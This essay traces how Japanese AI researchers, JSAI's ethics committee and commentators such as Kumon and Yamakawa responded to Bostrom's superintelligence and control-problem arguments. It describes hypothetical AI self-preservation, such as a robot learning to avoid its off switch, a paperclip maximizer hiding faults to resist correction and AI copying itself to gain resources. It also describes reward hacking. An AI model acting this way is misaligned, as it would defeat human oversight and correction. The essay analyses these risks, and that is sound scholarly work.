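According to Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, the media discussed every day whether AI would take many people's jobs. Two studies caused much of the excitement. Researchers at Oxford had estimated that about half of jobs might disappear, and in 2015 the Nomura Research Institute published a similar study of Japan.

The committee's paper cites at least six Japanese news items and programmes, which make a small sample of the coverage:

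| Date | Outlet | Subject | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2015 | Nikkei BizGate | Educating children who won't lose to AI | Schooling |
| 19 November 2015 | Asahi Shimbun | Memorial service for 71 Sony robot dogs | Attachment to machines |
| 15 May 2016 | NHK | "Angel or devil?" | Mixed |
| 6 June 2016 | Nikkei | JSAI's draft code of ethics | Safety and researchers' conduct |
| 8 June 2016 | Nikkei | Google's "emergency stop button" | Loss of control |
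| 12 July 2016 | NHK | Whether AI will surpass people in creativity | Human uniqueness |

Only the stop-button story is mainly about control. These items were chosen to illustrate particular points, though, so the proportions don't measure the coverage as a whole.

The way writers on jobs used the idea of AGI shows more clearly what happened to the question of control. The social theorist Shumpei Kumon (2017) summarises several of these writers in *人類文明と人工知能Ⅰ* ("Human civilisation and artificial intelligence I"). In 2016 the economist Tomohiro Inoue published a book with a subtitle about a "great collapse of employment" in 2030. He expected AGI to spread from about 2030 and the singularity to arrive in about 2045, by which time only around a tenth of the population would be working. His remedy was a basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

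Inoue accepted the first step of Bostrom's argument and expected it to happen soon, but the main question he drew from it was how to distribute income. That can be the main question only if somebody has already solved the control problem, so that the machines doing nearly all the work keep doing what people want and people receive the proceeds.

Motoaki Saito, the supercomputer developer who spoke at the Tokyo Singularity Summit, saw a danger of extinction. Kumon reports that Saito forecast a "pre-singularity" that would bring free food, clothing and housing and end ageing. The two promises make a pun in Japanese, since 不労 ("no labour") and 不老 ("no ageing") are both pronounced *furō*. But Saito added that if people handled this period badly, humanity might vanish from the universe before the real singularity. The dangers he had in mind came from human actions, including cyberwar and nuclear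 war.

Publishers helped keep attention on jobs. The Japanese edition of *The Lights in the Tunnel*, a 2009 book by the American entrepreneur Martin Ford, was titled *テクノロジーが雇用の75%を奪う* ("Technology will take 75% of jobs").

It is harder to show that discussion of jobs and 2045 crowded out the question of control, because that would require showing that control would otherwise have had more attention. Those topics may instead have drawn attention to it, since people who came to a lecture worried about their jobs may have first heard of Bostrom there. The evidence does support the claim that someone could follow the Japanese debate about AGI closely, including the predicted dates, and never encounter the question of what the machines would be trying to do.

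### Book reviews, and a reader who wanted a ban

Web searches also found no Japanese reviews of Barrat's or Bostrom's books, though some may exist. The translation of Bostrom's book came out in November 2017, so most reviews of it would have appeared in 2018 or later.

Just after the period, Katsuya Yamamoto reviewed *AI Genron* (2018), a book on the principles of AI by the Japanese information theorist and critic Toru Nishigaki. The review's abstract presents the book as an inquiry into what AI is and what it can and cannot do. The public fears Yamamoto mentions at the start are unemployment and a surveillance society.

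Kumon wrote the fullest response to Bostrom by a Japanese social theorist. The private think tank NIRA published it in August 2017, three months before the Japanese translation of Bostrom's book came out, and Kumon cites the book by the date of its English edition, 2014.

Kumon, of Tama University, had long described modern history as a series of S-shaped waves that start slowly, accelerate and then level off. He thought modern civilisation was levelling off while the next stage was already beginning, and that AI could take that stage in two directions.

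The first depends on narrow AI, which does particular tasks such as playing go or diagnosing an illness. Kumon thinks it could be a blessing if governments introduce a basic income and people learn to find meaning outside work. He doesn't expect narrow AI to develop into AGI by itself.

The second direction is AGI, where he largely follows Bostrom. He thinks some new approach might produce it one day, and that an intelligence explosion could then quickly create a superintelligence, with no guarantee that it would be friendly. He repeats Bostrom's warning that the machine might turn people into computronium, matter rearranged to do computing, in pursuit of its final goal. He also takes from Yudkowsky the possibility of what he calls 敵対的人工知能, "hostile AI". Yudkowsky's word was "unfriendly", which also covers a machine that isn't hostile to people but doesn't take them into account.

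Kumon's term for the danger is 存続危機, "crisis of continued existence", which avoids the ambiguity of "survival risk".

Kumon concludes that if nobody can rule these outcomes out, almost the only option left is a worldwide agreement to stop and prohibit the development of AGI. Bostrom, by contrast, wanted developers to solve the control problem before building the machine.

This is a very strong conclusion to draw from a possibility. FLI's research agenda starts from nearly the same premise but recommends only a modest amount of research. The ethics committee also admitted that nobody could prove the risk was zero, but thought it unrealistic to worry at the current stage of the technology. So the three mostly disagree about how much to give up for protection against a danger of unknown size. Kumon says openly that a ban means giving up any "superintelligent civilisation", and he thinks a sustainable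 human one is worth that loss. A permanent ban might itself count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, since it could destroy much of humanity's potential.

Kumon also quotes people who found the danger remote. Hiroshi Maruyama, chief strategy officer of the Japanese AI company PFN, said that extending the technology then foreseeable would not lead to AGI, and worried that fear of AGI would distract people from developing narrow AI. In a 2015 book, Matsuo called the idea of AI ruling people a joke, because existing systems could only do what someone had specified and handled exceptions poorly.

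Both are objections to step one, and Matsuo's depends on what AI could do in 2015. By 2017, according to Kumon, he admitted that research was moving two or three times faster than he had predicted a few years before, and he expected machines to understand the meaning of language to some extent within 10 to 15 years. What AI can't do yet is therefore a poor reason for calling the danger a joke, though this doesn't show that the danger is real.

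### Whether a dangerous machine needs a mind

Kumon defines AGI as a system that understands language, is conscious and pursues goals it has set for itself. Others used a similar idea of AGI to dismiss the danger. In JSAI's journal, Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues reported that Bengio and Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, had complained in 2015 about people who confuse intelligence with traits that humans owe to evolution, such as the desire to survive or dominate. Bengio and LeCun said that machines would not have these traits.

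They may well be right about that, and it is a good answer to the *Terminator* films, but not to Bostrom. The warehouse robot has no desire to survive, and it didn't set its own goal, since an engineer decided that it should get a point for each box. Yet it can learn to avoid the off switch because it would lose points by being off.

The claim that machines lack autonomy is harder to assess, because "autonomy" has several meanings. The control argument doesn't require machines to choose their own final goals, only to choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set and to act on that choice without asking permission. The objection has some force if autonomy is meant in this narrower sense. A program that only labels photographs makes no plans, so survival and extra resources wouldn't help it in the way Bostrom describes. The objection is a good reason not to fear many of the systems of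 2015, but a weaker reason not to fear AGI, which people wanted because it could work out for itself how to do unfamiliar tasks.

The definition affects what Kumon's ban would prohibit. If the agreement covered only conscious machines that set their own goals, a laboratory could build a paperclip maximizer and truthfully say it was not AGI.

Elsewhere, his own study includes a better distinction, from Issei Yamamoto, the developer of the champion shogi program Ponanza. Yamamoto separated 知性, the ability to design goals, from 知能, the ability to find a way to a goal. Ponanza had a great deal of 知能 but no 知性, and Yamamoto could not fully explain why its best settings worked. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean almost the same thing as Yamamoto's 知能.

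## Papers and meetings of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

In 2015 Arisa Ema, a specialist in science, technology and society at the University of Tokyo, wrote 「人工知能と未来」プロジェクトから見る現在の課題 ("Current issues seen from projects on 'AI and the future'"), a two-page guide to the organisations behind the English-language debate. The paper was for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), so its first readers were AI researchers.

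| Organisation | Founded | Ema's description of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Long-term choices facing humanity, including climate change and economic collapse as well as AI |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | No date given | Philosophical and ethical study of risks from AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology |
| FLI, Boston | March 2014 | Volunteer body that funds AI research with 10 million dollars from Elon Musk |
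| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), Stanford | December 2014 | Effects of AI on society and the economy over a century |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley | 2000 | Technical work on "Friendly AI", leaving public warnings to the others |

Ema noticed that the network of people at the centre was not very complicated. Nick Bostrom directed the Oxford institute and was also listed as a member or adviser at Cambridge, FLI and Berkeley, so similar warnings that Japanese readers found from all four were not fully independent.

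In her one sentence on *Superintelligence*, she writes that Bostrom discusses the threat that AI may pose to humanity and warns that researchers must work on avoiding it. She doesn't give his reasons. The debates about jobs and superintelligence involved some of the same people, and she points out that Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the Oxford study on disappearing jobs, thanked Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong in his acknowledgements.

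Ema also translated Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, but got the second half wrong. The English, which she quotes, covers threats that could "cause our extinction or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". She translated the second kind as 地球起源の知的生命体の生じる可能性をなくす脅威, "threats that remove the possibility of Earth-originating intelligent life arising". In Bostrom's definition, intelligent life already exists and loses its future, but in the Japanese it never comes into being. 可能性 can mean either "potential" or "possibility", and adding the verb 生じる ("arise") wrongly gives it the second meaning.

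Like Yamakawa's explanation of the term to FLI, the Japanese wording leaves out the case in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

Ema concluded that Japan had begun to discuss AI's effects on society but lacked money, networks, shared concepts and enough people from different disciplines. She thought researchers should ask whether their pioneering spirit had led them to underestimate those effects. They might be held responsible for harm they had not foreseen if they ought to have been alert to it, and "the technology is still being developed" would no longer be an excuse. She took as models the programmes developed around genetics and nanotechnology, in which social scientists and the public join the discussion early, and did not ask for research on the control problem.

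JSAI members had already read about machines surpassing people. *Editors' Introduction to "Singularity Age"* (Yamakawa, Wagatsuma and Yoshida, 2013) opened a special issue of the society's journal on "coevolution with superhuman intelligence". One discussion in the issue, *The Future of Singularity* (Dutton, Jacobstein and colleagues), included participants from the Oxford Internet Institute and Singularity University. *2045 年問題* ("The 2045 problem"; Matsuda, 2014) presented Kurzweil's forecasts to the society's conference, including his prediction that AI would become conscious in about 2029. Ema's paper added the term "existential risk" and named the people who used it.

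### The ethics committee in 2015

JSAI's ethics committee discussed FLI's open letter within weeks of its release. Seven people and a note-taker met at the University of Tokyo on 9 February 2015. According to the minutes on the JSAI website, they began by going over the aims of FLI and AI100. They were considering a public statement of their own, and remarked that ethics was only one item in FLI's letter.

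They mainly wanted to discuss effects that people might not notice. For example, society might be coming to value quick judgement over slow thought, which they believed would directly affect human dignity. They preferred a statement that reflected a Japanese sense of living alongside machines to one that treated technology as deciding everything.

Views on the singularity differed. One was that nobody had any prospect of building a machine that could truly design itself, at least within about ten years. Another was that the threat was the appearance of a superintelligence nobody could understand or control, and that whether a machine could design itself was irrelevant.

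The minutes use the loanword スーパーインテリジェンス for this, almost three years before it appeared on the cover of Bostrom's Japanese edition. This is fairly good evidence that someone at the meeting had come across his book or a report of it. The members nevertheless agreed that a singularity was possible within a hundred years.

The minutes don't include the name of the person who held the second view or any reason why such a machine would do harm. The committee posted them only in June 2016, so later editing may also have affected the wording.

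In June 2015 the committee debated in public, at the same JSAI conference in Hakodate. JSAI's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016) ("Third meeting of the JSAI ethics committee") describes a full hall and a panel of eight, with the society's president, Hitoshi Matsubara, joining in. Matsuo, the organiser, had prepared three questions:

- Will AI increase or reduce the number of occupations?
- Should AI be regulated?
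- What matters most for the ethics committee in helping AI to develop?

None of the questions was about superintelligence. The panel largely agreed that the mix of jobs would change but work itself would not disappear, although Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University expected demand for university professors to fall sharply.

They disagreed more about regulation. Matsubara and Hideaki Takeda, of the National Institute of Informatics, thought that AI should not or could not be regulated. Yamakawa accepted some regulation of its use. Makoto Shiono, a business consultant, pointed out that regulators have interests too, and might use AI themselves while stopping everyone else from doing so. Shumpei Kumon's later proposal for a worldwide ban on AGI has the same difficulty, since somebody would have to enforce it.

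Only Takeda's answer to the third question came close to Bostrom's subject. He thought it would be about 20 years before an AI could design itself. Until then every AI would have a human designer, so the designer's ethics were what mattered. But he added that artefacts have not gone through a process of selection and might therefore do harm. Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University wanted the committee to explain to society that AI technology was not frightening.

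By the following year the members also worried about who would speak for the field. In his slides for the open debate of 6 June 2016, which are on the JSAI website, Matsuo warned that people outside the AI community might issue hasty "three laws of AI". He wanted to keep the subject from becoming a political or marketing tool.

In his slides for the JSAI debate, Syun Tutiya, a guest, argued that AI researchers were not yet entitled to talk about the ethics of AI because they had not decided what responsibility they bore for their results and were only one part of a society that would contain AI. He proposed a professional code, partly so that researchers could declare that they were not a cult. The draft code before the meeting, which JSAI labelled as unfinished, acknowledged that AI's generality and potential autonomy might affect humanity in areas its developers could not anticipate.

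### The committee's article of September 2016

The committee's fullest statement on risk is 人工知能と倫理 ("Artificial intelligence and ethics"), the article by Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues in the September 2016 issue of JSAI's journal. All nine members signed it. According to a footnote, the committee had almost reached agreement on the opinions in it, so it is better evidence of a shared position than any one member's talk.

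It is still a small group. Five of the nine were AI researchers. The others were Ema, Shiono, a novelist and a science writer.

They begin with public fear, which they attribute largely to films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. They point out that machines had already surpassed people at arithmetic and in the quantity of knowledge available through the internet, without disaster. They then turn to books, citing Kurzweil on the singularity, followed by Bostrom and James Barrat as authors who sound an alarm about AI. All three, they write, have in common 自らを改変する知能, "intelligence that modifies itself". The basic worry, as they see it, is that such an intelligence will go on evolving beyond human control.

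This description fits Bostrom's step two, but it leaves out orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which are his reasons for expecting a highly capable machine to be dangerous. It also makes his book sound much more like Kurzweil's than it is, and omits the view in the committee's own minutes that self-design was irrelevant.

The reply was that no expert had found a workable way to build an AI that modifies itself and produces something better. Almost all the expert opinion in the committee's discussions was sceptical of risk from "AI itself". In a later footnote, the members wrote that this kind of self-improvement was on a very different level from the creativity of programs that could already imitate Picasso.

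They cite researchers abroad for support. Toby Walsh, editor of a leading AI journal, had given a talk called "The Singularity May Never Be Near" and openly expressed his displeasure with the alarm. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had said they were tired of the discussion. Andrew Ng, then head of Baidu's research laboratory, compared the concern to worrying about a population explosion on Mars after people have moved there.

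The committee presents these remarks as proof that experts everywhere felt the same irritation. They probably did, but an expert can be irritated by a debate and still want research on its subject, as did Bengio, who had signed FLI's letter.

The members then qualify their dismissal. They say that proving no risk exists would be a 悪魔の証明 ("devil's proof"), the usual Japanese expression for the impossible task of proving a negative. They add that experts have misjudged the possibilities of technology before, so the risk needs serious thought.

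The committee treated two pieces of research on deliberate and accidental harm very differently. A paper by Federico Pistono and a co-author described how someone might create a malevolent AI, on the principle that defenders need to study attacks. The committee thought the paper was a little sensational.

Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues preferred *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and summarised the five ways it describes in which an AI could cause unintended harm. The 2016 paper is by Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of them at Google. The warehouse examples below are illustrations and come from neither paper.

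| Source of the problem | What goes wrong | In a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Negative side effects | A robot that scores points for moving boxes knocks down whatever is in its way |
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Reward hacking | It moves one box back and forth all day |
| Checking the results costs too much | The system extrapolates from a few checks | A supervisor inspects one box in a hundred, and the robot guesses what good packing means for the rest |
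| The system has too little data or a poor model | Careless exploration | It tries driving at full speed to find out what happens |
| The system has too little data or a poor model | Bad decisions in unfamiliar conditions | After training in an empty building, it treats a person as another obstacle to push aside |

The committee found this paper convincing, along with Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on programs that learn to avoid interruption. The members wrote that these showed even AI specialists that dangerous things could certainly happen.

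So the committee accepted some risk from a machine's own behaviour, namely that a system could learn its task well and still do damage because of how people had specified the task. Specialists could picture such failures in existing systems, which probably made this risk much easier to accept than that of an intelligence explosion.

The committee also cited FLI's letter with approval. The letter's four areas of research appear in a passage about talking to society, just before a mention of the committee's own public debates. The article recommends more such dialogue so that people will understand AI correctly. It doesn't suggest that anyone in Japan should take up the four areas, although the letter was a call for research.

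### The paperclip maximizer in a footnote

The committee mentions Bostrom a second time in a footnote to "negative side effects", where it says he expresses the same idea with his paperclip maximizer.

The comparison between the warehouse robot and the paperclip maximizer is good up to a point, since both have objectives that omit something people care about and neither acts out of malice. A Japanese engineer who read the footnote would have understood Bostrom's example better than a journalist who compared it to *The Terminator*.

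But engineers also know how to fix a side effect. When the robot knocks down a shelf, the company switches it off, adds a penalty for broken shelves and restarts it. Bostrom's machine has a reason to prevent this repair, because with a corrected goal it would make fewer paperclips. If it is capable enough, it may hide the problem until nobody can switch it off. The footnote includes the badly chosen goal but omits the resistance to correction, so it presents a claim about superintelligence as a fault that the maker can fix in the next version.

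The missing part appears a few sentences away, in the committee's account of Orseau and Armstrong's paper. The committee accepted that a machine could have the wrong objective and that a machine could have a reason to avoid being switched off, but it didn't combine these two ideas, which together come close to Bostrom's step four.

The footnote also weakens the committee's reply to Bostrom's book. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have to modify itself, so if the example expresses "the same thing" as a problem that specialists found convincing, at least one of Bostrom's worries does not depend on self-modifying intelligence.

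### From the machine's goals to its users

After discussing self-modifying AI, the committee turns to the "human" risk, which it calls more realistic and in need of attention sooner. Its members explain that AI can serve many purposes, depending on the objective people give it. Their examples are the police robot in Dallas and programs that work on people's feelings. A company that knew everything about a customer might find a way of presenting a product that made a purchase certain, and they ask whether the company should be allowed to use it.

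These are real dangers, and some already existed in 2016. But the reframing assumes that a machine will pursue the purpose its user had in mind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contradicts this in its first category of accidents, in which the designer writes down the wrong objective. A well-meaning user can cause such an accident, so better ethics among users would not prevent it.

Near the end of the article, the committee returns to objectives, this time those of a whole country. Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues write that AI could do a great deal once people had settled society's 目的関数 ("objective function", the quantity a program tries to maximise). They admit that settling it would take extremely difficult discussion, as human history shows, but suggest that everyone might agree on the survival of the species, at least in general terms.

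This is close to Bostrom's problem of choosing a goal for a superintelligence. The committee treats it as a question for politics and the humanities about what kind of society people want, and Ema had ended with the same question in 2015. Bostrom would agree that the question is hard, but he also argues that a powerful optimiser could do great harm with a nearly right answer. For example, a machine told only to keep humanity alive might do so by confining everyone somewhere safe.

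The members also discuss a legal status for AI, 人工人 ("artificial person"), similar to a company's legal personality, and note that Jerry Kaplan makes the same argument in a book on work and the economy in the age of AI. They suggest that AIs might one day compete on safety as companies compete for profit. That would probably work for self-driving cars, whose accidents people can count, but it would work badly for a machine that behaved well in order to win the competition.

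### Three objections

The committee made three arguments against the idea that AI itself posed a risk: nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI, machines lack the will to survive that evolution gave people, and it was too early to worry.

Instrumental convergence does not need self-modification, as the paperclip maximizer shows. The first objection counts against an intelligence explosion, though less than it seems to. In his introduction to the Information Processing Society of Japan's January 2015 feature on the singularity, Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University argued that if computers can surpass human intelligence, it must follow that they will advance science and technology. That includes AI research, so a machine that could do an AI researcher's job could improve AI by ordinary research, without a special method of self-modification. "Must" is too strong, since progress might get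 harder as fast as the researchers get better. But what remains of the objection is that nobody in 2016 knew how to build human-level AI, which was true but is little evidence of when somebody would.

It is more persuasive as advice about research. Engineers can't test the brakes of a vehicle that nobody has designed, and early work on controlling an unknown machine may turn out to be useless. Orseau and Armstrong avoided this problem by studying reinforcement learning, a method already in use. The committee's favourable opinion of their paper is a reason to think some early work was possible.

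The second objection came from LeCun and Bengio, who found it reassuring that machines had not evolved, since people get their desire to dominate from evolution. The example of the warehouse robot that avoids its off switch is enough to answer this. Yamakawa later wrote, in a 2024 article on superintelligence and human-like AI, that a superintelligence might act to preserve itself. According to the committee's records, Takeda said at Hakodate that he found machines' lack of evolution worrying. The summary of his remark is brief, but selection presumably also gave people some of their restraint, such as sympathy and a dislike of killing neighbours, and a machine without evolved instincts would lack that restraint as well as the desire to dominate.

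Whether it was "too early" depends on how many years remain before a dangerous machine might arrive (*T*) and how many years of research it would take to make it controllable (*S*). The research has to begin within *T* − *S* years. Takeda's estimate of about 20 years was for AI that designs itself, but it can stand in for *T*. Researchers in 2015 could then have waited another 10 years if control takes 10 years to develop, but were already 10 years late if it takes 30. Nobody on the committee estimated *S*, and it is hard to see how they could have.

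Ng's comparison with Mars hides this problem, because overcrowding builds slowly. People would notice it decades before it became dangerous and could stop sending ships. If machines also improve slowly and show their faults as they go, Ng is right. If Bostrom's step two is right, or if a machine can conceal its aims, the warning may come too late to act on. The disagreement is about how much warning people would get, and knowing when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle that.

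The committee admitted that experts misjudge technology. This makes waiting riskier, because the first and third objections both rely on expert judgement of what is feasible. The admission does not show that the danger is near, since it could equally be further away than anyone thinks. The home-insurance argument in FLI's research agenda was meant for this kind of uncertainty.

Ema's signature on the article is a little surprising. In 2015 she had warned that researchers could not keep excusing themselves because a technology was still under development. A year later she signed a statement that experts found it unrealistic to worry at the present stage of the technology. The two are consistent if her warning was about jobs, privacy and other effects already in view, but she did not say so in 2015. Of the five organisations she described to her readers that year, Bostrom ran one and was a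 member of or adviser to three others.

Nagoya University's *2017 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* describes a four-year project that started in April 2016 under Kazuhisa Todayama. Its members planned to examine whether the singularity was a sound forecast and what "more intelligent than humanity" meant. They would then assume that some kind of singularity could happen, without first deciding that it was likely, and recommend how people should prepare. In 2017 they were studying the argument for an intelligence explosion. The project came from a faculty of informatics, outside the ethics committee, and its team included philosophers.

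### The journal's singularity series

JSAI's journal returned to the subject with a lecture series called "Singularity and AI", which began in *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 32 No.4 (July. 2017)* and had reached its fourth part by January 2018.

| Issue | Contributor | English title |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Hiroshi Yamakawa | Editor's introduction |
| July 2017 | Satoshi Kurihara | What Does It Mean "Exceeding Human"? |
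| September 2017 | Koichi Hori | What AI Researchers Can Do Around the Discussion on Technological Singularity |
| November 2017 | Takahira Yamaguchi | Meta AI Architecture for Practical Intelligence and Multiple Intelligence |
| January 2018 | Hideyuki Nakashima | AI Will Accelerate Exponentially But Singularity Is Not Near |

Yamakawa, Kurihara and Hori had all sat on the Hakodate panel. The titles are about whether machines will surpass people, when, and by what design. None mentions control, goals or existential risk. Titles are weak evidence of what an article contains, and Kurihara could have written about control despite his title. The titles better show how the editor expected to interest members, which in 2017 was still with Kurzweil's word "singularity".

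Hori's title is about what researchers can do around a discussion, which was also the committee's main concern in 2016. His own worry seems to have been different. In an article for the journal of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, he argued that AI systems that were each sound could still cause unforeseen trouble when they interacted, even if every developer followed the guidelines. Such trouble doesn't require a superintelligence or a badly chosen goal, and inspecting the systems one at a time would not reveal it.

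The control problem probably reached more JSAI members through the September issue's special feature on AI and society, edited by Koichi Takahashi and Tomohiro Inoue, the economist who had predicted the collapse of employment. According to the contents in JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 32 No.5 (Sep. 2017)* (2017), the feature included *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the agenda that accompanied FLI's letter. It takes up ten pages. If the journal printed it in full, members also received the long-term half, which discusses superintelligence. The committee's article a year earlier had covered the same agenda in two sentences.

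In November 2017 the journal ran a feature on AI in the mass media. JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 32 No.6 (Nov. 2017)* (2017) lists among its contributors Katsue Nagakura, the science writer on the ethics committee, who wrote about the gap between what the media and experts mean by "artificial intelligence". The committee had long believed that such a gap existed, but its summary of Bostrom on superintelligence was not much fuller than a newspaper's.

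Nakashima's contribution to JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 33 No.1 (Jan. 2018)* has the most definite title of the series, and he later revised at least the first half of it. Nakashima and Tsuda (2025), in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI systems are evolving faster than exponentially"), object that Kurzweil's argument covers only the increasing density of chips, not the programs that run on them.

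## Hiroshi Yamakawa's interviews and talks on brain-inspired AGI and risk

Hiroshi Yamakawa's interviews and talks give a much fuller record of his opinions than the titles in the singularity series he launched in JSAI's journal. Dentsu-ho interviewed him in Japanese in August 2015. He showed slides on AI risk at MIC's forum in March 2017, and three weeks later, on 5 April, he gave the Future of Life Institute a long interview whose topics include shogi and hibernating animals.

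FLI published that interview twice. The full transcript appeared on 12 October 2017, and a much shorter version, the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), followed eleven days later. The cuts make him sound milder. Both versions include his fear of a world in which too many people have weapons that could kill everyone, but the short one omits his warning that the risk will grow further if advanced AIs start making decisions themselves. It also omits his estimate of how fast an AGI might improve and his comparison of his own work to value alignment. In the full text, his ideal society lives "under the purview of a superintelligence", but in the short one it has the superintelligence's "support", which sounds more like help than oversight.

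### The arguments he took up

The Dentsu-ho interviewer asked about AI researcher Hugo de Garis's prediction of a great war between people who think humanity should make way for AI and people who put human survival first. Yamakawa found this rather unrealistic because it assumes that a superintelligence would certainly destroy humanity. He added that even a small chance of so much harm could not be ignored completely, a point similar to the home-insurance argument in FLI's research agenda.

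He then cited a warning from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about treating AI as a tool and simply giving it an objective. A machine told to win at chess can't accumulate knowledge if someone cuts the power, so it may copy itself to other computers over the internet. It may also try to get more computing power. As more of these means become goals in themselves, some could be hostile to people.

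This is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's fourth step, along with the reason for it. Yamakawa explained it to readers of an advertising company's magazine more than two years before Bostrom's book came out in Japanese. He credited the idea to Omohundro and cited Bostrom for the remedy of designing the AI's values and confining it properly. He thought people could make the risk small enough if they studied methods of control before AI surpassed them, but Bostrom is more pessimistic, at least about confinement.

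One slide from March 2017 illustrates the danger of giving an AI only a major goal with the example of a climate-control system that reduces the human population. This example is better than chess or paperclips in one respect, because many people want a stable climate and might be tempted to build such a system. The slides also use the Asilomar AI Principles, then about two months old. Yamakawa may have heard about them from Yutaka Matsuo, who had been at the Asilomar conference.

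He also accepted the idea of a very fast intelligence explosion. When the Future of Life Institute asked how long a human-level AGI would take to become vastly superhuman, he first pointed to shogi programs. One programmer or a small team had usually built them through steady improvement, without any breakthrough, yet the programs took only a few years to go from matching the best players to far surpassing them.

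Yamakawa thought AI might go from matching one person to matching all of humanity in a few days or a few months, unless something such as a shortage of electricity got in the way. Kurzweil had allowed 16 years for the same step. Yamakawa expected investment to pour in once AGI was economically useful. He also expected that an AGI could do the work of an AI researcher, so its owners could run great numbers of artificial researchers day and night.

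The example of shogi supports only the estimate of a "few years". The estimate of days or months depends on the artificial researchers, and adding researchers doesn't speed up everything. If an experiment takes a month to run, a million researchers still have to wait a month for the result. In Bostrom's terms, Yamakawa had a good argument that optimization power would increase enormously, but apart from electricity he said little about recalcitrance.

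In 2015 Yamakawa had described the singularity as a period of several years or a little over ten. The two estimates are compatible because the longer one includes the time when people are still doing part of the research. He hoped for a "soft" singularity that people would notice only afterwards, when they saw that more of their neighbours had stopped working.

FLI also asked whether it was too soon for safety research, and quoted Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. JSAI's ethics committee had cited the same comparison with approval seven months earlier. Yamakawa answered that it was not at all too early. He blamed 正常性バイアス ("normalcy bias"), the tendency to assume that things will stay fine because they have been fine so far. He conceded that the assumption is often right, but thought people should correct for it in this case.

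Normalcy bias can explain why people are calm, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to be. Yamakawa's estimate of speed is a stronger reason for concern, since an intelligence explosion that takes only months would give little warning.

FLI's question also included the objection that safety mechanisms are hard to design for an AGI of unknown architecture. Yamakawa could give an unusual answer because he thought he already knew roughly what the architecture would be.

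### Value alignment through likeness to the brain

The whole brain architecture approach uses the brain only as a rough wiring diagram for a machine with hundreds of modules. Yamakawa told FLI that deep learning could already partly explain about half of what the neocortex does. Researchers had matched reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia and were making progress in modelling the cerebellum. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that a third of the work was complete.

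Yamakawa gave several practical reasons for copying the brain, including that it lets engineers see the whole plan before they finish the parts. The reason relevant to risk was that he expected a brain-like machine to behave like a person and share human values more easily than other machines would. An AI that looks after children, for instance, needs to understand how a child feels. He thought this was equivalent to what FLI and others called value alignment.

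This changes the method more than the aim. FLI treats value alignment as a problem to solve for whatever kind of machine people build, while Yamakawa hoped the choice of machine would solve much of it. He told Dentsu-ho that an ethics specialist at an international conference had explained to him that human ethics contains contradictions, so nobody could easily write it out in logical form. A machine that picked up its values as a child does would not need a written list. Yamakawa had long been interested in how people form their values, which was why he took up reinforcement learning around 1990.

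The childcare example does not fully support his argument, because understanding a child's feelings is different from caring about them. A con artist understands people's feelings very well, and a paperclip maximizer might too if that helped it get more metal.

Deciding what the machine should be rewarded for is a bigger difficulty. Two childcare robots could have identical brain-like wiring, but one is rewarded when the child is happy and the other when the child is quiet. They may learn equally well and become equally good at reading faces, but neither Yamakawa nor I would trust the second one with a child.

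A brain-like machine would therefore need something like human rewards as well as a human-like brain structure, and Yamakawa didn't tell FLI where the rewards would come from. His laboratory was studying how a machine might learn basic physics as a baby does, on the grounds that an AI that didn't learn this way would not develop like a human. Such learning may well help a machine see the world as people do, but it doesn't determine what goals the machine will have.

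Not all human values are safe, either. People have nearly the same brain architecture and still disagree violently, and Yamakawa's greatest fear was that some people would choose to destroy the rest. The argument that human likeness would help communication is more convincing. He expected people to find it comparatively easy to talk to a superintelligence designed to think like a human, and they would probably also notice more easily when something was wrong with it.

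In 2015 Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho that the first human-level AGI would resemble a brain if his approach succeeded, but that the resemblance might not survive once AIs began designing their own successors. Given his later estimate of days or months, the safety benefit of that resemblance might disappear soon after people began to need it.

One possible reply, which he didn't make in either interview, is that an AGI that really had human values would want its successors to have them too, whatever their wiring, because instrumental convergence implies that an agent usually has reason to keep its goals unchanged. But the AGI would have to know how to build a more intelligent machine with the right values, so it would face the same control problem that people do.

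Yamakawa's 2024 article gives AGI's likeness to the human brain a smaller role. It presents human-brain-like AGI as a bridge between people and superintelligence, able to think as people do at close to a superintelligence's speed. This AGI doesn't have to pass its own values on to the superintelligence, but the superintelligence must be willing to listen.

### The big red button

When FLI asked Yamakawa about the greatest existential risk of the century, he first explained the difficulty of translating the term, then compared two situations. In a large field where everyone has a bamboo spear, he said, people are very unlikely to wipe each other out, but in a small room where everyone has a bomb, it doesn't matter who sets one off. Ten people in the room might manage to watch and trust each other, but he said nobody can imagine trusting ten billion.

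Yamakawa argued that technology makes weapons stronger and distances shorter, and that defences usually come later, so there will be periods when people can destroy humanity but cannot prevent it. AI could make this worse by helping many countries to build missile fleets or dangerous nanotechnology. It could also add new decision-makers, if AIs begin to act for themselves. He gave the same answer when asked separately about the greatest risk of AGI.

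Bostrom's scenario requires only one machine with the wrong goal, whereas Yamakawa worries that a growing number of actors, human or artificial, could end the world.

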